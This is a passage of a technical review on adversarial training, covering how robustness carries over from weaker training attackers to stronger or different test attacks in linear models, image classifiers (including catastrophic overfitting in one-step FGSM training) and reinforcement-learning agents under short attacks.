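Training at a budget of 0.2 protects up to 0.417, about twice that budget, and training at 0.4 protects up to 1.0. Protection fails at the average strength of the features that the training attacker left in use. Each of those features is stronger than the training budget, so in this model protection always extends beyond that budget.

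Protection increases in steps as the training budget grows. Training with a budget of 0.11 removes the twenty weakest features and protects up to 0.417, just as training with 0.2 does. Training with a budget of 0.09 removes no features, so it produces the ordinary classifier.

The drop at the other end is equally abrupt. Measured in errors, the retained benefit falls from 100% at a test budget of 0.4 to zero at 0.5. At 0.5, the untrained classifier has a margin of −8.5, the one trained at 0.2 has −0.5, and matched training gives +0.5. Weak training therefore gains 8 of the 9 points of margin that matched training gains, or 89%, but with a margin of −0.5 the classifier still gets every input wrong.

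When the test budget rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the margin of the classifier trained at 0.2 falls from 1.3 to 0.1, so the true transfer gap is 1.2. If the feature is the weighted sum, both Lipschitz constants are 1 and the variation is $6\times0.4 = 2.4$. The variation bound is therefore twice the true gap. It does not rule out a margin as low as −1.1, although the classifier still answers correctly. The bound does rank the classifiers correctly, at 10.4 for the untrained one, 2.4 for the one trained at 0.2 and 0.4 for the one trained at 0.4.

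Protection extends past the training budget here because of linearity. If we add another feature that contributes 1.0 to the margin while the attacker's budget is below 0.25, and −5 from 0.25 on, training at 0.2 keeps it because the training attacker cannot affect it. At 0.25, the other six features have a combined margin of 1.0, so the new feature brings the total to −4 and protection ends just past the training budget.

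Discarding features also reduces the margin on clean inputs, from 4.5 to 2.5 and then to 1.0. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for noisy features. With unlimited data, the robust and ordinary classifiers have the same clean loss if the training budget is below every feature's average strength. If the budget is above all of these strengths, the robust classifier has the higher clean loss, and more data widens the difference.

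### When a stronger training attacker does harm

The attacker in the example lowers all features equally, which makes the weak ones useless and the strong one the safest to use. An attacker that concentrates on the strong feature can have the opposite effect. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove that with few training examples, raising the training budget can raise the error under attack.

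In their setting an input has $d$ coordinates. The first equals $r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and so reveals the label perfectly. The rest are random noise. The attacker may shift only the first coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so the attack can never erase the label. Clarysse and colleagues call such an attack directed, because it spends its whole budget on the information that identifies the class. There are fewer training examples than noise coordinates, and training finds the linear classifier that separates the attacked examples by the widest margin. Its error under attack is

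$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}{\tilde\varphi}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tilde\varphi$ is a positive random quantity that depends on the data and the test budget but not on the training budget. As $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ rises, so does the error.

The simulations used 1,000 coordinates, 50 examples and $r=12$. With noise of standard deviation 1 and a test budget of 4, the middle of the theorem's range for $\tilde\varphi$ is about 2.2. At that value, the error rises with the training budget, from about 0.4% with ordinary training to about 4% with training at a budget of 2 and about 19% with matched training at 4.

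This happens because the attack moves every training example towards the true boundary, which shrinks the useful difference between the classes. Fifty examples in 1,000 dimensions lie far apart in the noise coordinates by chance, so a maximum-margin classifier can then get a wider margin by separating them by their noise. It becomes less sensitive to the attack, but only because it relies less on the one coordinate that matters, and its ordinary error rises faster than its sensitivity falls.

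This setting is narrow, with a linear model and noiseless labels, but the result carries over to some image experiments. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, with an attacker that covers part of the picture with a 2×2 black square, adversarial training produced more errors under attack than ordinary training did, though it produced fewer with enough training examples. The workshop version of *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* describes similar harm on photographs of birds, where the attacker blurs the bird or changes the light on it. The test-time attack covered every blur setting and 65 brightness levels, so a poor gradient search cannot explain the result.

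### How much attack it takes to change the model

A training attacker can also be too weak to make any difference, like the budget of 0.09 in the worked example. Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training* (2022), look for the budget at which adversarial training starts to behave differently from ordinary training. For linear regression with $d$ features and $n$ examples, and an attacker limited by the overall size of the change, they prove that this critical budget is of order

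$$\varepsilon^* \sim \sqrt{d/n}$$

Well below $\varepsilon^*$, adversarial and ordinary training follow nearly the same path and end at models that differ by less than ordinary sampling noise, so the adversarially trained model cannot be much more robust. Well above $\varepsilon^*$, the paths separate. If there are also at least about as many features as examples, the fitted coefficients shrink towards zero and the model predicts zero for every input.

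"Phase transition" is a slightly misleading name for this, because there is no exact budget at which the behaviour flips. The theorem describes what happens as the budget becomes vastly smaller or vastly larger than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

For neural networks, they use a stand-in for $\varepsilon^*$, the budget at which the adversarial training loss rises to the level of an ordinary network's loss on clean test images. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, that level was 0.184. Adversarial training ended with a loss of 0.180 at a pixel budget of 0.5 and 0.215 at a budget of 1, which puts $\varepsilon^*$ at about 0.5. The usual training budget of 8 is sixteen times that. Even Hou and Liu's weakest training budget, 1, was above the threshold, which is consistent with it having helped a good deal at larger test budgets.

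Since $\varepsilon^*$ falls as $n$ grows, a weak attacker changes the model more when the dataset is large. This is a second reason the amount of data matters, in addition to Clarysse and colleagues' theorem. Xing and colleagues offer $\varepsilon^*$ only as a sign of which regime the training is in, not as a rule for choosing the training budget.

### If the developer knows the attacks

Learning theory separates the cost of being attacked from the cost of not knowing the attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, settle how many examples a learner needs when it knows the set of permitted changes. Their measure of a model class is its VC dimension $v$, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class withstands every permitted change, then a learner can, with probability $1-\delta$,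 get its error under attack below $\eta$ using on the order of

$$\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

examples. This is the same as for learning with no attacker at all, up to a constant factor, and it holds for every possible set of changes. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had proved the same rate slightly earlier by a different route. The best previous bound could be exponential in $v$.

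Plain adversarial training does not achieve this rate. For some classes with $v=1$, it fails on new examples even if it finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the attacked training examples. Every other method that has to pick a single classifier from the class also fails on these classes. The successful learners train many classifiers on random subsets of the data and take a majority vote. Each classifier may be fooled by some permitted change to almost any new example, but different changes fool different classifiers. For any one change the attacker picks, most of the votes are correct.

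Montasser also shows that the vote can need many classifiers. Three are enough for an optimal learner when there is no attacker, but some classes require $2^{v+1}-1$ training runs when there is an attacker. A learner that makes fewer runs has at least a one-in-three chance of an error above 20%, however many examples it has.

These theorems close the sampling gap, but they give no guarantee outside the set of changes the learner was given. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) provides one weak link to a larger set. It proves that a learner that is strongly robust to changes within some radius can be turned into one that is robust at twice the radius, but only on a small share of inputs. This result applies to the newly constructed learner, not the original classifier.

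*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies training against the worst data distribution near the observed one. It finds that a guarantee on new data generally requires a larger attack budget in training than in testing.

### If the developer does not know the attacks

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) criticizes the standard theory for fixing one type of change, because a learner realistically cannot know that type. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what a learner can do without a description of the permitted changes. The learner needs some access to the attacker instead, and the guarantee depends on the kind of access.

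The most helpful kind is a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns a permitted change to the example that fools the classifier or certifies that none exists. The simplest algorithm cycles through the training examples, updates the classifier on each change the oracle returns, and stops after a full pass in which the oracle returns none.

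The procedure is guaranteed to stop if the class of classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class is right about all of them. Each damaging change counts as one such mistake, so when the dimension is finite, a good learner makes only finitely many, and needs only finitely many examples and oracle calls.

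If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no fixed number of oracle calls is enough. One example is the class of classifiers that label a number positive when it lies below some cut-off. An adversary can force about ten mistakes if there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, as in a binary search, and unlimited mistakes if the cut-off can be any real number. This class has VC dimension 1, so learning is easy if the learner knows the permitted changes. A learner that does not know them must discover them through the oracle. More ordinary data cannot replace the calls, because the number needed here must grow with the Littlestone dimension even if the learner knows the data distribution exactly.

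Montasser and colleagues' more elaborate algorithm needs fewer examples, but the number of calls it needs is exponential in the VC dimension and a related quantity. Montasser's voting method reduces the number of calls to a polynomial.

Nobody has a perfect oracle for a large neural network, because finding the worst change is generally intractable, and cryptographic constructions can prevent any efficient search from finding it. Montasser and colleagues can still give a guarantee with an imperfect attacker such as PGD, but it covers only future attacks by that same attacker, and only if the attacker does not learn or adapt. They knew of no formal guarantee for ordinary adversarial training with PGD, even against new attacks by PGD.

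The remaining kind of access is to a live attacker after deployment. The learner sees each successful attack with its correct label, and updates. The total number of successful attacks is then at most the Littlestone dimension, however the attacker adapts, as long as it makes only permitted changes. So the learner doesn't need a perfect oracle, and the attacker can change over time, which the guarantee for an imperfect attacker doesn't allow. But the developer has to accept that some attacks will succeed.

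Partial knowledge of the test attacker can replace access to it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the developer knows the family of attacks but not which member it will face, for example pixel changes up to some unknown size. Each attack is a set of allowed changes, and the sets are nested, each inside the next. If some classifier in the class withstands the true attacker perfectly, and the VC dimension is finite, the developer can learn a robust classifier from examples alone. The developer finds the largest set in the family for which some classifier still gets every training example right under attack, and trains against that set. The true attacker's set cannot be larger, so the problem becomes the easy one, in which the training attacker is at least as strong as the test attacker.

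If no classifier withstands the true attacker perfectly, examples alone are no longer enough, even for nested sets, because the developer does not know how many training errors to accept and so cannot tell where in the family to stop. This applies to CIFAR-10 classifiers, since matched training at a budget of 8 leaves more than half the images misclassified under attack.

A perfect attack oracle would solve the problem for nested families. Lechner and colleagues have a method that needs no access to the attacker, for cases where a perfectly robust classifier exists but the attack could come from any of several nested families, such as pixel changes or rotations. The developer trains a classifier for each family, and the system answers only when they all agree. Declining to answer counts as an error on an unaltered input, but not on one the attacker has changed.

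## Image classifiers trained with weaker search, smaller changes or other kinds of change

Nobody has a useful guarantee of how well a trained neural network will resist a stronger attacker than the one used in training, so researchers have to measure how much protection carries over. Image classifiers suit these experiments because researchers can change one thing about the training attacker and keep everything else the same. They can weaken it by giving it fewer search steps, limiting it to smaller changes or having it make a different kind of change.

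### One search step instead of many

FGSM, which takes a single step, was the first attacker used in training, and Goodfellow and colleagues also tested their network with it. In 2016 other researchers introduced an attack that takes several smaller steps, and networks trained against FGSM failed under it. Most researchers then dismissed one-step training as ineffective.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived FGSM training with a small change. Their version first shifts every pixel by a random amount within the budget, then computes the gradient at the shifted image rather than at the original, as plain FGSM does. It takes one step and pulls back any pixel that has moved too far. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 8 (out of 255) and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points.

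| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 | 7.9 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

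With a random start and a step of 10, one-step training came within 4.6 points of seven-step PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. If an ordinary network gets nothing right under this attack, as Hou and Liu's did at the same budget, the retained benefit is about 91%. Wong and colleagues call the two methods equally effective, but they base this partly on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network under a weaker test. PGD training did better when both methods used the same network and test.

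The test attack could have missed failures in the one-step model. To check for this, the researchers trained small networks on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, then used integer programming to calculate the exact share of images that had no damaging change within 0.1. This share was 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The calculation doesn't rely on an attack finding the damaging changes, so this robustness is real, although a budget of 0.1 is a much easier test than 0.3. The exact calculation at 0.3 was too large to run.

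They concluded that "Defenders don't need strong adversaries during training", but the two zeros in their results show that this holds only under narrow conditions. A step of 10 worked, but a step of 16 left no robustness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network trains normally for a while and becomes fairly robust. Then, within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack used in training. A developer who tests only against that one-step attack will not notice the failure.

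In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been finding changes almost as damaging as PGD's.

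They traced the collapse to the shape of the loss surface. FGSM finds the worst change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, because the direction that looks worst at the image then stays worst all the way. To measure how nearly this holds, they took the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

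They call the average of this quantity gradient alignment. It is 1 when the loss is linear around the image and close to 0 when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. A newly initialized ResNet-18 starts at about 0.85, which is why FGSM works well early in training. During the collapse, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

The failure happens roughly as follows. FGSM training lowers the loss at only one changed version of each image, the one that the gradient leads to. The network can achieve this either by becoming robust to every change within the budget or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient leads to a harmless version while damaging versions remain elsewhere. Once the surface has bent, the attack examples are no harder than clean images, so the network is in effect training on clean data. Its clean accuracy improves, and training no longer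 penalizes the damaging changes.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, mapped the bent surface by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM steps of various sizes. The network had trained with steps of 8. It remained accurate against a step of 6, but its accuracy fell sharply at a step of 2. It had learned to answer correctly at the original image and around the step-8 image, but not in a region between them. They call this epsilon overfitting. The budget of 8 had always allowed a step of 2, but the training attacker never tried one.

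The collapse happens too fast for the usual once-per-epoch measurements to track. Pan (2026) retrained a network with plain FGSM in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saving its weights every 100 batches. Between one saved copy and the next, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Copies saved every 25 batches showed that the fall took about 75 batches. The images that the network had classified correctly by the smallest margins tended to fail first, some of them more than 100 batches before the typical image.

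Training doesn't undo the damage because gradient descent follows the training loss, which hardly changes in the direction that would restore robustness. Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the network's weights to the collapsed weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, yet the collapsed weights had lost 69–77% of the robustness.

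Two other accounts describe what the network has learned or lost. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to react to one particular pattern in the input. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with a bent loss surface. The second paper also distinguishes the sudden collapse from robust overfitting. Robust overfitting is a gradual loss of robust accuracy on new images late in training, and it happens with multi-step attackers too.

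### Variety or size?

Researchers have disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues credited the greater variety of perturbations it produces. Without a random start, FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, up or down, so a network can learn to be robust only to changes of that size.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to end at the same extreme values. Training against this restricted PGD gave 50.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD and 0.0% for FGSM. Evidently, training required an attacker that took several steps to choose among the extreme changes, but did not require changes of intermediate size.

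Their own explanation is that a random start makes the change smaller. Part of the step cancels the random shift, and clipping removes more, so the average change is about as large as moving every pixel by 7. They therefore tried plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start. At a test budget of 8 it reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. With a step of 8 it reached only 36.4%, even though they stopped training before the collapse. Training with the smaller budget therefore protected better than training with the full budget, because a single step is more accurate over a short distance.

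### What prevents the collapse

With a random start, the collapse happens only at larger budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM worked up to a budget of 6, and adding a random start extended this to 9. At 10, robust accuracy was 0%. Two-step PGD also collapsed at large enough budgets, so the problem is not limited to one-step attacks.

Stopping training before the collapse preserves part of the protection, but a smaller share as the budget grows. At a budget of 8, one-step training with a random start and early stopping kept about 90% of the benefit of ten-step training, again assuming that an ordinary network scores zero. At a budget of 16, it kept about 73%, with 22.2% robust accuracy compared with 30.7% for ten-step training.

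GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at a budget of 32. But its extra gradient computations made FGSM training about three times slower, which removes much of the speed advantage of using one step.

Teymourian and colleagues get similar information almost free. Training already computes one gradient to make the attack and another to update the weights, so their method compares the two. Let $g$ be the gradient before the attack step, $p$ the signs of its entries, and $g'$ the gradient after the step. The method sets the next step size to

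$$\alpha^* = \min\!\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big), \qquad v = \frac{p^{\top} g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

If the surface is flat, $g'$ equals $g$, so $v$ is 1 and the attacker takes the largest allowed step. If the surface bends, $v$ falls and the step shrinks. With the paper's settings, the largest step is 16 out of 255, and the step at $v=0$ is about 5. The method uses a running average of $v$ from earlier batches and gives each pixel a random fraction of the step.

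The difference was largest on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Their method scored 35.5% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and AAER, two earlier methods that work on CIFAR-10, each scored 1.9%. The team searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on both datasets. A fix that prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on other images.

In Teymourian and colleagues' ablation, the adaptive step size mattered much more than the variety from random fractions, to which they attribute part of their success. Removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random fractions lowered it only to 45.4%.

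### How good one-step training is now

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks, data and training schedule, with three runs of each. The fast methods all used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and improves most models, so the fair comparison is with PGD training that also uses it. Here are some of the accuracies under AutoAttack at a budget of 8, along with a later result from Pan.

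| Training method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 32 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 43 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 | 63 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 117 |

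Several fast methods seem to do better than plain PGD, the stronger training attacker. The best of them do about as well as PGD with weight averaging, in roughly 40–50% of the training time. NuAT also matches PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, but it does worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets. Teymourian and colleagues found the same problem on medical images.

These results also depend on the strength of the test attack. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped design, scores 56.0% under 50-step PGD, compared with 54.2% for PGD training with weight averaging. Under AutoAttack, LIET scores slightly lower than that method.

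Plain FGSM scores 37.3% here and 0% in the earlier experiments because Pan and Yao kept whichever version of each network did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images, so they usually discarded the collapsed versions. A stronger attacker thus helped to select every model, even those trained only against a weak one. This takes little extra computation, since the stronger attacker has to run only once per epoch on one or two thousand images. Much of the apparent success of weak training attackers depends on using a strong attacker to select models in this way.

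Pan also uses the monitoring attack to decide when to intervene in training. The network trains against a one-step attack, with a penalty on differences between its scores on clean and attacked images. If accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, the developer resets the weights to their running average, which takes much longer to collapse than the weights themselves.

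Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Four successes are weak evidence of reliability, since they are statistically consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. A reset can also fail if it comes even one epoch late. One run ended at 50.6% with the 8-point threshold but at 7.9% with a 10-point threshold, which delayed the reset by an epoch, after the weight average had already deteriorated. Resets don't rescue plain FGSM either, because its weight average eventually drifts along with the weights. No resets occurred on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the gains there come from the underlying training method.

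An attack used to monitor training must be strong enough to detect a collapse. After one collapse, Pan's three-step probe showed accuracy rising to 86%, while a ten-step attack broke the network. Ten steps can also be too few, since another of Pan's collapsed runs still scored high against 10-step PGD on held-out images. In Pan and Yao's comparison, three CIFAR-10 runs of a method called ELLE averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD (standard deviation 8.8) and 32.5% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.3). Two healthy runs and one at about 37% under PGD and 3% under AutoAttack would produce these figures.

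### Smaller changes in training than in testing

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained networks against 10-step PGD at a budget of 8, then tested them at budgets of 4, 8 and 12.

| Dataset and network | Clean (%) | Test 4 (%) | Test 8 (%) | Test 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | 86.8 | 69.1 | 48.5 | 35.7 |
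| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 58.8 | 41.0 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 37.0 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 44.2 | 25.7 | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 44.7 | 25.3 | 14.2 | 8.7 |

Accuracy declines steadily as the test budget grows, with no sudden drop at the training budget of 8. At a test budget of 12, the networks keep between 61% and 74% of the accuracy they had at 8. Adding search steps reduces accuracy much less than raising the budget. For the WideResNet, increasing the steps from 10 to 100 at a budget of 8 lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, while increasing the budget from 8 to 12 at 10 steps lowered it by 12.8.

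These figures include no model trained at a budget of 12, so they cannot separate the effect of a weak training attacker from the effect of a harder test. Even models trained and tested at the same budget do badly when that budget is large, as the 30.7% at a budget of 16 shows. Hou and Liu's grid does include such matched models, and in it most of the benefit remained when the test budget was twice the training budget.

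On MNIST, by contrast, raising the attack budget a fifth above the training budget removed most of the protection. Gupta and colleagues trained a small network at a budget of 0.3, where it classified 91.4% of attacked digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 64.5% at 0.33 and 13.4% at 0.36.

Gupta and colleagues trained a second network on clean digits first and on attacked digits later. At 0.3, the two networks were almost equal, at 91.4% and 91.9%. At 0.36, the second classified 62.2% correctly, against 13.4% for the first. They don't report how much results varied across repeated runs on MNIST, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But the example shows that a model's score against the training attacker can be a poor guide to its score against a slightly stronger one.

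### Curricula that strengthen the attacker

Gupta and colleagues call their two-phase method delayed adversarial training. They got the idea from attacking a finished network with adversarial examples generated using its earlier versions. The finished network misclassified the examples from early epochs little more often than clean images, so the compute-heavy search had achieved little in those epochs.

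Their method trains on clean images until the training loss levels off, then switches to full-strength PGD. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, this cut training time from 14.7 hours to 7.8 and raised robust accuracy from 48.5% to 49.7%. Switching too late lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The switch has to come before the developer reduces the learning rate, because after that the weights change too slowly for the network to adapt to the attacks.

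Other curricula from the same period use an attacker throughout training. One, from 2018, gradually increases the number of PGD steps. Wang and colleagues objected in 2019 that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attacker's strength, and instead measured it by how close the search had come to converging on a worst change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention a third approach, which starts with FGSM and switches to PGD later. This is reasonable partly because gradient alignment is high early in training, so one step is nearly as good as many at that stage.

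All of these curricula end with the strong attacker, so they reduce the computation needed for matched training but are not evidence that a weak attacker alone is enough. The delayed method also did not extend protection to larger budgets on CIFAR-10, where the WideResNet scored 35.5% at a test budget of 12, against 35.7% with ordinary adversarial training.

### Other kinds of change

A test attacker may change the image in a way that the training attacker could not. In a 2025 study of continual training, Dai and colleagues trained two WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They trained one against changes of limited overall size (the square root of the summed squared changes was at most 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1) and the other against changes of at most 8 out of 255 to each pixel. They tested both networks against twelve attacks, eight of them from ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of unforeseen attacks.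 The table gives accuracies for ten of the attacks, and its last two rows cover all twelve.

| Test attack | Trained on overall size (%) | Trained on per-pixel size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | 70.0 | 59.4 |
| Per-pixel size | 29.4 | 51.0 |
| Warping (StAdv) | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Warping (Elastic) | 45.1 | 51.0 |
| Recolouring | 33.7 | 56.3 |
| Snow | 24.6 | 36.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.1 | 39.4 |
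| JPEG | 64.2 | 54.0 |
| Wood | 70.9 | 64.2 |
| Glitch | 80.3 | 75.9 |
| Average over twelve attacks | 44.3 | 48.7 |
| Union of twelve attacks | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Training with a limit on per-pixel size protects better against changes limited by overall size than the reverse. Assuming an ordinary network scores zero under both attacks, per-pixel training retains about 85% of the benefit against the other attack, and overall-size training retains about 58%. Neither training attacker can make all of the other's changes, but the per-pixel attacker can make larger ones overall. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so moving each by 8 out of 255 produces a change with an overall size of about 1.74, more than three times the other attacker's limit.

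How well protection transfers to another kind of change is hard to predict from the name of that change. StAdv and Elastic both bend the image, yet the first network classifies less than 1% of images correctly under one and 45% under the other.

Average accuracy is the mean over the attacks, so good results against Glitch and Wood can offset a complete failure against StAdv. Union accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so a single attack that nearly always succeeds can bring it close to zero. This makes union accuracy a better measure of protection against an attacker who can choose the method.

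Neither measure subtracts an ordinary network's score, so if Glitch is a mild attack, adversarial training might account for little of an 80% accuracy against it.

Methods that improve transfer usually make something else worse. Dai and colleagues tried a penalty on how much random noise changes the network's scores. For the network trained on changes limited by per-pixel size, it raised accuracy under StAdv from 6.3% to 42.3%, but lowered accuracy under the training attack from 51.0% to 40.6% and clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0%. In a separate run with changes limited by overall size, a penalty on how far the training attack can move the scores raised StAdv accuracy from 2.1% to 48.2%. It lowered clean accuracy by less than two points but doubled the training time.

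### Adding attacks to a trained network

Instead of hoping for transfer, a developer can update the network when a new kind of attack appears. Dai and colleagues began with a network trained on overall size and introduced three further attacks in turn, with ten epochs of extra training each time. In the simplest version, the extra training used only the newest attack. These are the accuracies after each stage, in percent:

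| Latest training attack | Overall size | Warping (StAdv) | Per-pixel size | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Warping (StAdv) | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| Per-pixel size | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| Recolouring | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

When a network is trained on one attack after another, it gains protection against each new attack but loses much of its protection against earlier ones. Training on warping raised accuracy under warping from 2.1% to 54.5%, but two stages later it had fallen to 3.9%. Training on warping also cut accuracy under per-pixel changes from 28.4% to 6.1%, removing protection the network had gained without being trained on such changes. Training on a new attack can also restore protection against an earlier one. Training on per-pixel changes brought accuracy under the first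 attack back up from 45.5% to 70.5%.

Repeating the older attacks during training prevents most of the forgetting. If the developer trains on the worst of the known attacks for each image, the final union accuracy is 36.0%. Picking one known attack per batch, favouring those that currently cause the most errors, takes less compute and reaches 29.4%. Adding the penalty on score movement raises that to 34.9%.

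Training a new network on the worst of all four attacks from the start gave 37.4% and took 61 hours. The worst-attack updates and the lower-compute scheme with the penalty each took about 27 hours, including the initial training. The penalty did not improve on the worst-attack updates in union accuracy, but it did help against attacks the developer had not yet seen. After the warping stage of the lower-compute scheme, accuracy under recolouring was 63.3% with the penalty and 51.1% without it. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch on all the attacks worked better than updating.

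Experiments like these can attribute a difference in accuracy to one factor because each attacker has a stated budget and the researcher controls the rest. An attacker who can repaint an object, photograph it from any angle or edit the picture freely has no stated budget, so a researcher cannot train the matched model needed to calculate the retained benefit. Averaging over more kinds of attack does not solve this problem, because the average depends on which attacks the researcher includes and how strong each one is.

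## Agents trained against attackers that act for a short time

An attack on an image classifier affects only the picture attacked, but an attack on an agent can also affect later steps, because each step starts from the state the last one left. A disturbance that does little harm in one step can do a great deal over fifty. An attacker that acts for longer can therefore drive the agent into states that a brief attacker never reaches, even if both do the same thing at each step.

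### A car drifting out of its lane

Suppose an attacker moves a self-driving car 0.3 m to the right at every step, perhaps by tampering with the steering, and the agent steers back 0.2 m. The car drifts 0.1 m per step, and the road edge is 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. If the attack stops after three steps, the car is 0.3 m off centre and the agent needs two more steps to return. If the attack continues, the car reaches the edge after 15 steps. If the agent can steer back at least 0.3 m per step, the attack cannot push the car to the edge, however long it lasts.

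With a push $a$ and a smaller correction $c$, the offset after $K$ attacked steps is

$$x_K = K(a-c)$$

A somewhat longer test shows little sign of the failure. With a 12-step window, four times as long as the three-step one, the car is still on the road at 1.2 m.

A second agent could correct the car's position by 0.2 m when it is within 0.3 m of the centre and by 0.3 m when it is further out. Under three-step attacks, the car never gets more than 0.3 m from the centre, so the two agents behave identically and earn the same return. Training on three-step windows therefore doesn't favour the second agent, even though under a sustained attack it holds the car at 0.4 m while the first agent lets it leave the road.

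To withstand attacks of any length, the agent must recover enough at each step to cancel the attacker's push in every state that a longer attack can reach. Some drift is tolerable if it stops before the edge, as it does with the second agent. Short attacks cannot establish this protection because they never take the agent to most of those states.

An agent may also learn to wait for a short attack to end. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is quicker when the view is clear, but the wide one is safer in fog. If the fog during training always lifts after a few steps, the agent can learn to stand still and then take the narrow bridge. In permanent fog, waiting doesn't help, and the agent has never practised using the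 wide bridge.

Defences that consider only one step at a time may also be unreliable. Some earlier methods trained agents to keep their actions nearly unchanged when an observation changed slightly. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, those agents were not robust enough against attackers that planned to cause the greatest loss over a whole episode.

### What timing does to an agent without adversarial training

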